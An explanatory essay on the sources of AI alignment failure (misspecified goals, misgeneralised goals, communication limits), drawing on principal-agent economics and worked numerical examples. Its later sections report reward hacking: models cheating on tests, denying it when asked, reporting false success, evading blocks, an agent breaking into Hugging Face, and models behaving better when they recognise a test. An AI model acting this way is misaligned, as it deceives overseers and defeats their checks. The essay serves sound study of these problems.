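# Sources of AI alignment failure and the remedies suited to each

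## Principals, agents and how an AI system gets its aims

AI alignment is the work of getting an artificial intelligence system to act as the people behind it want. It can fail because people state the wrong goal, because the system learns a different goal from the one they stated, or because the people and the system cannot exchange the information they need. The remedy depends on the cause, so rewriting a goal will not help much if the system never learned the goal as written. Neither rewriting the goal nor retraining the system will supply a fact that only the user knew.

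Much of the theory for sorting such failures is older than the technology and comes from economics. Economists call the person or body on whose behalf a task is done the principal, and whoever carries it out the agent. With AI, the principal may be a developer, a business or a private user, and the agent is the system. (The AI industry also uses "agent" more narrowly, for a model with tools that pursues a goal under little supervision.)

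### The principal-agent problem

When a woman takes her car to a garage to have squealing brakes fixed, she is the principal and the mechanic is her agent. She wants safe brakes at a low price, while he would like a good income for modest effort. She hired him because she does not know how to fix brakes, which also makes it hard for her to judge his work. The economist Kenneth Arrow made this point in 1968, writing that "the principal can never hope to completely check the agent's performance" (quoted in Laffont and Martimort, 2001, *The Theory of Incentives I*).

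Hidden action, or moral hazard, is one of three information problems that Laffont and Martimort distinguish. It arises when the agent does something that the principal does not see. For example, a car owner may not see whether a mechanic replaces the brake pads or merely cleans them. In an early example, Adam Smith reported French landowners' complaints about tenants who split the harvest with them. The tenants used the landowners' cattle for haulage, where they kept all the profit, instead of for ploughing.

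Hidden characteristics, or adverse selection, are facts about the agent that the principal does not know when she hands over the task. The car owner does not know how skilled the mechanic is or what the job costs him.

Non-verifiability is a less familiar problem in which both sides know the facts afterwards, but no third party can establish them. A car owner and a mechanic may both hear that the brakes still grind on cold mornings, yet the noise never occurs when an assessor is in the car. An agreement to pay only for quiet brakes is then worth little, because no court could enforce it.

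A difference in goals is not enough to cause these problems. If the owner could see and understand everything the mechanic did, she could pay him for exactly the work she wanted. Laffont and Martimort conclude that a contract could perfectly control an agent who had different goals but no private information. Carroll (2021), in *Contract Theory*, likewise holds that fully informed parties would have essentially no incentive problems to solve.

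Sometimes a contract works even when the agent's actions stay hidden. Carroll's simplest model shows how, illustrated here with made-up numbers. Suppose careful work brings a business 100 and takes effort the worker values at 30, while careless work brings in 60 and takes effort valued at 10. On a flat wage, the worker will be careless. Now suppose the worker keeps all the revenue but pays the owner a fixed fee of 70. Careful work leaves the worker with 100 − 30 − 70 = 0 and careless work with 60 − 10 − 70 = −20, so the worker takes care even though nobody is watching. The owner collects the full 70 the job can yield, assuming the worker has no better offer elsewhere. The arrangement fails if the worker dislikes risk or could not cover a loss.

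A principal-agent problem can also arise when both parties have the same goal. Suppose the mechanic is the car owner's brother and wants only what is best for her. He fits brake pads that work well in town, unaware that she is driving over the Alps with a trailer the next day, because she didn't think to mention it. The philosopher Travis LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, concludes that in economics competing incentives are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a principal-agent problem.

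Not every economist would say that a principal and an agent with the same goals can have a principal-agent problem. Laffont and Martimort call conflicting objectives and decentralised information the two basic ingredients of incentive theory. They place the case of shared goals in a separate field, the theory of teams, which studies how people who want the same thing should pool what each of them knows. The disagreement is mostly about the word "problem". An incentive problem requires conflicting goals, but a delegated task can go wrong even when goals are shared. The broader sense of "problem", which includes those failures, is more useful to anybody trying to get a task done properly.

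### What changes when the agent is an AI system

Human agents have interests of their own, but LaCroix argues that an AI system has no inherent values and gets its objectives from the people who build it. The system and its builders therefore have no built-in conflict. Conflict arises because nobody can specify an objective completely and correctly, so in LaCroix's view a misaligned objective can be enough by itself to cause an alignment problem. An employer uses a contract to influence what a mechanic does without changing the mechanic's own goals. An AI system's objective both sets its goals and directs its behavior, and there may be no separate mechanism to correct an error in it.

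LaCroix also describes these objectives as "programmed", which is too simple for current models. Developers write the formula or choose the graders that score a model's behaviour, but they do not write the tendencies that the model ends up with. An older distinction from Chester Barnard fits better. Barnard was a telephone executive, and Laffont and Martimort treat his 1938 book as the first general theory of incentives in management. He separated two ways of getting effort out of people, which were offering them inducements and changing their states of mind. Economists have mostly studied inducements. Training an AI system is closer to the second method, but developers have far more direct access to the "mind" in question than any manager has had, though little ability to inspect the result.

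All three information problems have counterparts in AI. LaCroix matches hidden action to internal operations that people cannot observe, hidden characteristics to opaque networks whose abilities users do not fully know before relying on them, and non-verifiability to the difficulty of checking whether an output meets the objective. This last counterpart stretches the original idea. In economics the principal knows the truth and only the court does not, but someone who receives ten thousand lines of AI-written code may not know whether it meets the objective.

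In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Tom Davidson and a co-author set out several limits to how much of the economics carries over to AI. Most models assume that somebody can enforce contracts and that the principal knows every action open to the agent. Economists also rarely study agents who are cleverer than their principals. After an extensive search, Davidson and his co-author found only two papers in which the principal was the less rational side. They put a hypothetical case to the microeconomist Daniel Garrett, in which a principal rewards an AI system for cutting carbon dioxide, thinking only of carbon capture, and overlooks a chemical reaction that would also cut it but would kill everyone. Garrett replied that such a model is easy to write down, and that economists may have paid it little attention because the conclusion follows so immediately. The lack of papers on such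 disasters is therefore no evidence against them. The models can show how a given kind of failure follows from given assumptions.

### How a current model gets its aims

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build a general-purpose model in stages. In pretraining, they feed billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound to a neural network, a web of simple processing units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. When the network makes an error, which with text usually means a wrong guess about what comes next, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the error smaller. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

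At this point nobody has stated a goal such as honesty or helpfulness, but the model has already absorbed a great deal about what people want and how they talk about it. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Claude models should behave, Anthropic expects Claude's reasoning to "draw on human concepts by default" because human text makes up so much of its training.

In the next stage, fine-tuning, developers continue the training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. They are now stating a goal, but only by example. A thousand polite and accurate answers imply a standard, but more than one standard may fit them.

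In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of output more likely. The grades may be based on the preferences of human raters. For mathematics and computer code, where a program can often check the answer, developers use automatic rewards. Whoever or whatever assigns the scores sets the stated goal at this stage. The learned goal is whatever tendency the adjusted weights now produce, and the developers have to infer it from behaviour or from imperfect tools for looking inside the network. Grades also convey little information, since a rater's preference for one answer over another shows which the rater judged better but not why.

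Written principles can fill some of that gap. Fortune (2026) reported that under Anthropic's "Constitutional AI" method, the model criticises and revises its own responses during training against a written list of principles, so that the company does not rely on human feedback alone. The first list, from 2023, drew on sources including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. A much fuller document replaced it in January 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution*, the company uses the text at various stages of training, and Claude itself uses it to create synthetic examples for further training. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, mentions that the text is also used to rank responses.

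A document of this kind is the most explicit statement of a goal anywhere in the process, but stating a goal does not ensure that a model adopts it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, trains its models towards a comparable document, the *Model Spec* (2025), in which it acknowledges that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the text. An AI company also does not always want its models to adopt the company's own goals. OpenAI explains elsewhere that it aims to benefit humanity but does not want its models to pursue that aim autonomously. The models are meant to work under a "chain of command", which includes the Model Spec and any relevant instructions from OpenAI, a developer or a user.

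Those instructions arrive last, when the model is in use, and normally don't change its weights. A request to "tidy up this spreadsheet" states a goal, but the model interprets it using what it learned earlier, including its sense of what tidying is for. Several parties may give instructions at once. Anthropic uses the economists' term and lists three kinds of "principals" for Claude: Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on its models, and the end users. Their wishes can conflict, and LaCroix treats the question of whose goals should count as a separate dimension of alignment.

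The model also sends messages back, including answers, questions and warnings, and many recent models write out intermediate reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they reply. Developers collect feedback from this use and often fine-tune again, so the stages overlap and repeat. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the public and policymakers have limited knowledge of how companies develop most of the advanced models, and know least about systems that companies use only internally.

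### What counts as an alignment failure

In an alignment failure, a system could have done what its principal wanted but did something else, because its goal was wrong or because either the system or the principal did not give the other the information it needed. A system that cannot solve an equation lacks an ability, which is not an alignment failure, and better training in mathematics might supply it.

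The same output can belong to either category. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, lists fabricated information under reliability, alongside flawed code and misleading advice. A model that invents a reference may be unable to tell real references from false ones. Or it may have internal signs that the reference is false but produce it anyway, because confident answers scored better in training. More knowledge might fix the first problem, but the second requires changing what training rewards.

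In misuse, the bad intention is the user's. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), written at Google DeepMind, defines misuse as a user deliberately having the system cause harm against the intent of its developer. A model that helps a criminal break into a power company has done what the user asked. It may have gone against its developer's wishes, so one could call this an alignment failure relative to the developer. But the main remedies are different, and consist of restricting who can use dangerous abilities and watching for people who try to use them.

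Shah and colleagues use a narrower definition of misalignment than the one above. It covers harm that a system causes for reasons that its designers would not endorse and that are "intrinsic", meaning that they lie in the system or its training. Harm can also have "extrinsic" reasons, which lie in circumstances about which the system has no information. Their example of the extrinsic kind is a normally funny joke about death, told to a user who is at a funeral but has not mentioned it. They class this as a mistake, and they set mistakes aside because they are concerned with severe harm and expect ordinary safety engineering to make it unlikely that mistakes will cause any.

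That is reasonable for their purpose, but for choosing a remedy, the funeral joke should count as an alignment failure. The model may have had enough tact and lacked only the information about the funeral, which the user had. A better reward function would not have supplied that information, but asking the user might have. Another of their examples, in which an AI system overloads a power line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance, could be either a communication failure or an accident. If a repair crew knew and had no way to tell the system, communication failed. If nobody knew, it was an accident, and calling it misalignment would explain nothing.

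### Who decides, and who tells whom what

Two families of formal models help to analyse these situations. In both, one side knows a fact about the world that the other does not, and this fact, which theorists call the state, affects which action is best.

In a delegation model, the principal first fixes a set of permitted actions. The agent, who can see the state of the world, then picks one, and both receive payoffs that depend on the state and the action. The car owner is delegating when she tells the mechanic to go ahead with any repair under £300. A higher limit lets him make more use of what he knows, but it also gives him more room to serve his own interests.

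These models usually leave out wages, which makes them easier to apply to AI than models of contracts. Davidson and his co-author still doubt that they will help, because restricting an AI system's actions amounts to confining it, and the models assume that the confinement holds. The objection is sound in one respect, since no delegation model can show that a software barrier is secure. But if a barrier does hold, someone must still decide how much to allow the AI system to do inside it, and the models address that decision.

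In a signalling game, one player, the sender, knows the state and chooses a message or some other visible act. The receiver sees the message but not the state, and chooses the action. Both players' payoffs can depend on the state and the action, and sometimes on the message too. The mechanic who phones to say that the brake discs have worn through is a sender, and the owner, as receiver, has to decide whether to pay for new ones. How far she should believe him depends on what he gains if she does, and on whether an honest mechanic could send a signal that a dishonest one would lose by copying.

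Either the user or the AI system can be the sender. A user sends a message when describing a task for the system to act on, and receives one when the system gives advice. Many working arrangements combine models of delegation with models of communication. For example, a person may delegate file edits to a coding assistant but require it to explain itself and ask before it deletes a database, then decide whether to believe what it says.

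## Three sources of failure in one simple model

Models of delegation and signalling usually take both players' goals as given. But the people who build an AI system also have to give it a goal, and the goal can change in the process. For the system to act as its principal wants, four things have to agree: what the principal wants, what the specification requires, what the agent comes to pursue, and what the agent does. These form a chain in which each depends on the one before. Alongside this chain, the principal and the agent also send each other messages.

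### Where the chain can break

Values are misspecified when the specification rewards or asks for something other than what the principal wants. The specification is everything used to tell the system its goal: reward functions, training examples, written principles and instructions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which AI systems that received feedback on their answers became better at persuading the people judging them, but gave correct answers no more often. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) adopts Ortega and Maini's (2018) distinction between the ideal specification, which the designer intended, and the design specification, which the designer implemented. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), on AI coding agents, describes a similar "requirement gap" between what people intend and the requirements they state.

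Misgeneralised values are a mismatch between the specification and the goal that the agent learns. The specification was right wherever developers applied it, and the mismatch shows only in new situations. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) stresses that the agent pursues the other goal competently, so a system that merely breaks down in unfamiliar conditions does not count. In a well-known experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end anyway. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the agent had learned to go to the end of the level, which in training had always led to the coin.

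A communication limit is a bound on what principal and agent can convey to each other, through lack of words, time, knowledge or trust. Even if the agent has the right goal, it may choose the wrong action because it lacks a fact that only the principal has. Failure can also come from limits on what the principal can learn from the agent. LaCroix points out that a system with a perfectly specified objective can still fail if people cannot effectively monitor or verify its outputs.

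A failure comes from a particular link if repairing only that link would remove it. For misspecified values, the repair is to correct the specification. For misgeneralised values, it is to keep the specification and make the learned goal match it, for instance by training in the situations that were missing. For a communication limit, it is to supply the missing information. The funeral joke is a communication failure, since the model lacked only the fact that the user was at a funeral.

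The first two definitions can overlap, and other schemes separate the sources of failure differently. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind say that misgeneralisation can occur when a specification is "underspecified", meaning that several goals fit it equally well in training but differ on new data. *Alignment of Language Agents* counts the training environment as part of the specification, so a badly chosen environment would be the designer's specification error. For choosing a remedy, it is more useful to ask whether training rewarded anything the principal did not want. If it did not, developers have no wrong reward to correct and need a different remedy.

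### An example with a watering machine

An invented example quantifies the three sources of failure. A gardener (the principal) has a machine (the agent) that waters a tomato plant once a day. The right amount each day is w litres, where w is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. The loss is the squared error, so an error of 0.2 litres produces four times the loss of an error of 0.1 litres. The error is always measured from what the gardener wants, regardless of what the machine's makers reward.

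In the case of misspecified values, the machine has a sensor that measures w exactly, but its makers reward it for giving w + 0.1 litres, and it learns to give exactly that amount. The loss is 0.1² = 0.01 every day, in training and in use. The makers would see a perfect score because they are measuring distance from the wrong target.

In the case of misgeneralised values, the sensor works and the makers correctly reward closeness to w. But they train the machine in a cool spring, when w never rises above 0.8, and it learns the rule "give w, but never more than 0.8". On every spring day, this rule gives the same amount of water as the simpler rule "give w". Both rules have a training loss of 0, so the makers cannot tell from the loss which one the machine has learned.

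Once the machine is in use, w ranges from 0 to 1. On four days in five nothing goes wrong, and on the others the machine falls short by w − 0.8. The average loss over all days is the integral of (w − 0.8)² from 0.8 to 1, which is 0.2³/3, or about 0.0027. This is less than the 0.01 from the wrong target, but on the hot days alone the loss averages about 0.013, and it reaches 0.04 when the plant needs a full litre.

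In the communication-limit case, the machine's goal is right on every kind of day, but it has no sensor. Only the gardener knows w, and she can communicate it only through a dial with five settings. Her best plan is to split the range into five equal bands, each 0.2 litres wide, and turn the dial to the band that contains w. The machine then gives the middle of that band, which is 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 litres. When all values in a band of width d are equally likely, the average squared error around its middle is d²/12. The loss is therefore 0.2²/12 = 1/300, or about 0.0033, both in training and in use.

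No other way of using the five settings would do better. For an evenly spread quantity between 0 and 1 and k messages, the smallest possible average squared error is 1/(12k²), a classic result that *Minimum Distortion Quantization with Specified Output Distribution* (2026) rederives. If the gardener used four settings for the lowest 0.4 litres and the fifth for everything above, the loss would rise to about 0.018. She could avoid all but 1/300 of that loss by using the dial differently, and the remaining 1/300 comes from having only five settings. The same distinction applies to a badly worded instruction to an AI system, which better wording may improve up to a point.

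Even when a sender and a receiver share one goal, some loss remains if they have fewer words than things to say. *Voronoi Languages* (Jäger, Koch-Metzger and Riedel, 2009) studies this case. With two words for a number between 0 and 1, they do best by splitting the range at 1/2. The receiver then guesses 1/4 or 3/4, and the average loss is 1/48. More generally, the paper shows that an efficient language uses every available word, and that the receiver interprets each word as the best single estimate for the cases it covers.

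*On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers* (Mguni, Ma and Wang, 2026) gives a medical version. A patient who rates pain from 1 to 10 has to use the same number for every severity within a tenth of the range. This leaves the model that reads the rating with an average squared error of 0.1²/12. More data or better training would not reduce that error, but letting the patient add a description or a photograph might.

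### Three repairs

The gardener can have the makers correct the target to w, have them train the machine on the full range of days, or double the number of dial settings to ten. The table gives the average loss in use after each of these repairs alone, assuming that a retrained machine learns a rule with the best possible score.

| Source of failure | No repair | Correct the target | Widen the training | Double the messages |
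|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspecified values (target is w + 0.1) | 0.0100 | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Misgeneralised values (never above 0.8) | 0.0027 | 0.0027 | 0 | 0.0027 |
| Communication limit (five messages) | 0.0033 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 | 0.0008 |

Each repair helps only in its own case. Wider training does not fix a wrong target, because the makers would also reward 0.1 litres too much on the extra days. It does fix the machine that never gives more than 0.8 litres, since that rule now loses points on hot days and "give w" does not. More dial settings do not help a machine that can already measure w. LaCroix makes the general point that reducing misalignment in objectives does not guarantee less misalignment in information, or the other way round. Mguni and colleagues prove a related result for language models, where errors of objective and errors of communication set separate lower bounds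 on the loss.

Doubling the messages cuts the loss to a quarter, because the bands are half as wide and the error is squared. Twenty settings would cut it to a quarter again, but no finite number would bring it to 0. A complete repair would be a sensor that shows the machine the exact value of w. The test can therefore give a misleading "no" when a repair is only partial, so it helps to check whether the loss keeps falling as the repair improves.

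A change can also lower the average loss without fixing the broken link. The machine that learned never to exceed 0.8 litres gives 0.02 litres too little on average. Suppose the gardener corrects for this by adding 0.02 litres to every day's amount. The average loss falls from about 0.0027 to 0.0023, but the plant now gets too much water on more than four days in five and still gets too little on hot days.

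### The repair test on real systems

Researchers already run tests of this form on AI systems, though mostly on the steps of a single task. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) examines failed runs by AI agents on mathematics, coding, web search and medical browsing. For each step, a language model proposed three small corrections. The researchers substituted each correction for the original step and worked out how the rest of the run would have gone. They counted a step as responsible if at least one correction turned the failure into a success. This produced repairs for 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7%. That figure is less certain than it looks, because only the coding tasks could actually be re-run, and a model predicted the outcomes for the rest.

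The step-by-step method repaired the smallest share of failures, 21.9%, on hard web-search questions. Bonagiri and colleagues explain that in many of those runs the agent had never retrieved the information it needed, and rewording one step could not supply it. On the coding tasks, the step-by-step method repaired 41.2% of failures, while a rival method in which the model criticises and rewrites its own answer repaired 80.3%. The rival method is probably better for someone who only wants working code. But it made larger edits, and when many things change together, a successful repair does not show which of them caused the failure.

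*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) found two ways in which repairing a single component can mislead. It examined a system that wrote captions for photographs. One component listed words that seemed to fit the picture, another turned the words into candidate captions, and the last ranked the candidates. Crowdworkers corrected one component's output by hand, and the researchers then ran the rest of the system on the corrected version. Fixing the ranking improved the captions by 27% and fixing the word list improved them by 18%, although the system's designers had assumed that fixing the word list would help more. Fixing the caption writer improved them by only 3%.

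Sometimes a correct repair made the result worse. The word list for a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses wrongly included "computer". When the list contained only the right words, the caption writer treated a bear in glasses as unlikely and described a person instead. Nushi and colleagues also warn that two components may depend on each other so closely that fixing either one alone achieves nothing, while fixing both greatly improves the result. A negative repair test therefore does not rule out a fault in one link when another may also be broken. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that misspecified and misgeneralised goals can occur together, although either is enough to cause misalignment.

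### What the example leaves out

The watering machine example has one fault at a time and involves no deception. An agent that could recognise training might give the right amount of water during training and a different amount afterwards, in which case training it on more kinds of day might not fix the problem.

The example also has only one principal. Suppose instead that two people share the garden, and on some day one wants 0.4 litres and the other 0.6. If the machine gives 0.5, each suffers a loss of 0.01, and any other amount would raise their average loss. This loss would remain even if the makers measured both wishes exactly and trained the machine on every kind of day. Losses like this fall under LaCroix's separate dimension of whose goals count, though in practice that dimension interacts with objectives and information. In predictive policing, for example, biased arrest records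 are a poor proxy, and the communities most affected are the least able to get the system's behaviour corrected.

Finally, the example assumes that w exists before anyone builds the machine. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* observes that people often discover what they want from a program only by using it, and that requirements can go wrong through change as well as through omission, ambiguity or conflict. After a summer of large, watery tomatoes, the gardener may find that she prefers small, sweet ones, which need less water. She could not have told the makers this in the spring, even if her dial had more settings.

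## Misspecified values and how to repair them

The makers of the watering machine got one number wrong and only had to change it to repair the machine. Specifications often fail because something is missing from them, which is harder to repair. In 2026, several versions of ChatGPT got into the habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) recounts OpenAI's explanation. The company had trained a model with a reward meant to bring out a "Nerdy" persona. Answers that mentioned mischievous creatures happened to score higher, and nothing in the reward limited how often the model mentioned them. OpenAI then used such answers to train further models, which picked up the habit too.

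### Why specifications leave things out

Lawyers and economists know this problem from contracts. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019) start from the ideal of a complete contingent contract, which would specify in advance what the agent receives for every action in every state of the world. Real contracts fall well short of this ideal. The parties don't foresee some circumstances, and others would cost more to write down than they are worth or depend on facts that no court could check. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose because they expect to learn more and renegotiate later.

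Reward functions have gaps for much the same reasons that contracts do. Designers cannot think of everything, their time is limited, and they do not know how to make a machine learn some of the things they value. They may also plan to improve the reward later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also draw a more worrying parallel, to a party that notices a gap in a contract but keeps quiet because raising it would give away useful information. Similarly, a capable AI system that expected its makers to rewrite its reward could withhold information to keep the old one.

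Yet people work under incomplete contracts all the time, usually without serious harm. Suppose a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room, and it learns its route while the room is empty. If someone then puts a vase in the way, the robot knocks it over, because its reward doesn't depend on the vase. A human worker on the same terms would walk around it. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but law and custom supply the missing term. If she broke the vase, she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed.

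Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will need this kind of outside support. The robot would need to predict what the people around it would condemn, and count that condemnation against an action. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think writing a community's norms into the machine is as hopeless as writing a complete contract, because the right answer changes with the circumstances. The robot can break the vase if the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients, but perhaps not if the patients believe that breaking it would anger the gods.

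Predicting what people find acceptable is a much smaller obstacle now than it was in 2019. A language model trained on millions of accounts of people's quarrels can usually tell whether people would object to breaking a vase. But it may not give that judgment enough weight when it acts. Rogero describes models that cheated on tasks even though their written reasoning mentioned the instruction forbidding it.

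### What happens to the things a proxy omits

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what the principal values, as when passed tests stand in for working software. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an agent that pursues a proxy. The principal values L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another. The proxy counts only J of these L attributes, with J < L, and the agent raises the proxy score step by step, ignoring the rest.

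Suppose an AI system has ten hours of computing time a day, which it can spend on adding features to a program (a hours) or checking the program's security (b hours). The true value is ln(a) + ln(b), where ln is the natural logarithm. Each extra hour on a task adds less value than the one before, and as the hours on either task approach zero, the total value falls without limit. The proxy for this value counts only a. The system starts with two hours on each task and six hours unused.

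| Hours on features (the proxy score) | Hours on security | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.39 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |

At first the proxy works well. The system spends the six spare hours on features, which doubles the true value. Any more time for features has to come out of security, so the proxy score keeps rising while the true value falls, eventually below its starting level. The system never reaches the best split, which is five hours each and has a true value of 3.22.

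Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this result does not depend on the particular numbers. They assume that the true value and the proxy both increase continuously with the attributes they include, that every attribute uses up limited resources, and that the agent eventually brings the proxy score as close as it can to the highest feasible level. The theorem also requires that, for any level of true value, the feasible states worth at least that much form a compact set, which roughly means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Finally, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Under these conditions, the agent will push the true value below any given level.

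Among the states with a true value of at least 2.20, which is ln(9), the one with the highest proxy score has nine hours of features and one of security. The system can still raise its score by taking a little more time from security, so it does. This pushes the true value below 2.20, because no state with a score above nine is worth that much. The same argument works for a true value of 1 or −100.

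Both conditions matter. If a company rule guaranteed at least one hour a day for security, the system could at worst spend nine hours on features and one on security, which is still better than the start. If the true value were a + b, the total would be 10 however the system split the ten hours, so its preference for features would do no harm. Overoptimisation happens only when trade-offs are worthwhile at first and later stop being so.

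The paper's example is a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. They put the first two in the proxy because those are easier to measure. The total value rises, levels off and then drops quickly. It ends up below its starting point whichever two attributes the designers put in the proxy.

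The model is harsher than real life in one respect, because all its attributes compete for the same resources. In practice, a program that passes good tests usually also works, and a proxy can serve well for a long time. But the theorem doesn't show when the decline begins. In the example, six more hours spent on features doubled the true value, and the next 1.9 hours wiped it out. A good early record is therefore weak evidence about what harder optimisation will do.

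### How often current models game their specifications

Reward hacking, or specification gaming, means scoring well on a specification in a way its designers did not want. The classic cases come from video games and simulations, such as a boat that circled to collect power-ups instead of finishing its race. Researchers now measure it mostly in software work, where automatic tests serve as a proxy for whether a program works.

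One way to measure reward hacking is to set tasks that have no honest solution. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview covers tests of this kind. According to a web summary called *Reward Hacking*, Mythos Preview cheated 37.5% of the time on impossible coding problems, compared with 45% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. Because honest work could not succeed on these problems, the rates are not estimates of how often the models cheat in everyday use.

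Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is an independent comparison of 20 models on ordinary tasks. It has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives further figures, including 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

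Rates for a single model can vary widely from test to test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that on one benchmark Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. In one environment built to tempt models, Fable 5.2 took a shortcut 34% of the time, but only 7% of the time when the prompt began with a line announcing a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected its predecessor, which went from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a model may get a low score on a recognisable test partly because it recognises the test.

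Task difficulty also affects how often models cheat. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) recorded reward hacking rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, but models that behave well on its standard tasks may start to cheat on harder variants. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found that on hard problems, leading coding models tend to obtain the answer instead of deriving it. Rogero cites an audit by the coding company Cursor in which a second model reviewed 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a set of programming problems. It judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution.

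This also happens outside software. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models the UK AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. The research company Transluce searched coding sessions with real users for false reports of success and attempts to weaken monitoring or review, and rated nearly 2% of the transcripts as severe.

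Researchers disagree on whether more capable models cheat more. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found larger problems in smaller models, whereas Cursor's figures mostly show the opposite. The independent evaluator METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model on its suite of software tasks. Researchers agree more widely that the cheating has become more elaborate.

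None of these tests trains the model, so the tendency to cheat must come from earlier training. The most likely source is training on graders that accept cheats, and Thaman associates reinforcement learning with higher rates of cheating. But a benchmark score alone cannot show that training rewarded cheating, because a model could also have learned from correct rewards to value passing tests for its own sake, which would be a misgeneralised goal.

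### Revising the specification as failures appear

The obvious repair is to add whatever the proxy left out. In the features-and-security example, the principal might check when the system is spending eight hours on features and two on security. An extra hour is then worth about 1/8 for features and 1/2 for security, so she switches the proxy to security. The system then moves hours from features to security, and she stops it when each has five.

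Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this can work in general. If the proxy always counts the J attributes that currently matter most at the margin, small improvements in the proxy score also improve true value. The guarantee lasts until the J + 1 most important attributes matter equally. It also requires an agent that does not waste resources. A wasteful agent might destroy security to gain slightly more features, and the principal can do no better against the worst such agent than to switch it off immediately. The agent must also change the world slowly enough for people to react, and must not interfere when they change its goal.

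For language models, the easiest revision is to add a line to the prompt. METR tried this in 2025 on a task where a model cheated in 80% of attempts. The rate was still 80% with "Please do not cheat", 70% with "Please do not reward hack", and 95% when the prompt asked the model to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended. Small differences between prompts may be due to chance, but none of these prompts came close to solving the problem.

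Newer models respond better to instructions not to hack, though not reliably. Such an instruction cut Mythos Preview's hacking rate on impossible coding problems from 37.5% to 20%, according to the summary of Anthropic's tests. A similar instruction raised Opus 4.6's rate from 24% to 31.6% on impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen.

Whoever writes a prompt can forbid only what they have thought of. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants detectable loopholes in tasks and varies how much the prompt reveals about them, to test whether a warning also protects against exploits its writer did not anticipate.

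Closing loopholes one at a time has the same limitation. When Qwen's developers blocked some of the commands their agents used to reach GitHub, a site for sharing code, the agents tried others. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents went much further and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on a test. Each revision closes only the routes developers know about, and a more capable agent may find others.

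### Better graders

Developers can also improve the grader so that it no longer rewards cheating. Zhao and colleagues give coding agents a description of a program and a set of visible tests that check each feature separately. Hidden tests then combine the features as a real user would. All the leading agents pass nearly all the visible tests, and the gap between the visible and hidden pass rates measures how much less finished a program is than it looks.

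*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found hidden tests much less useful. A language model judge caught clear-cut cheating very well, and hidden tests added little. The tasks may explain the difference. *EvilGenie* used self-contained programming problems, where a typical cheat is to write the expected answers into the code or edit the test file, and a judge can see that by reading. In a large program, features that work separately but fail together may leave no such evidence in the code.

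Many graders have simpler flaws. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, sorted past incidents into eight recurring patterns and turned the patterns into a checklist for benchmark designers. They argue that a benchmark should be secure by design, as software that faces attackers should be. This seems right, because an agent under pressure to score well will search a grader for weaknesses even if nobody intended it to.

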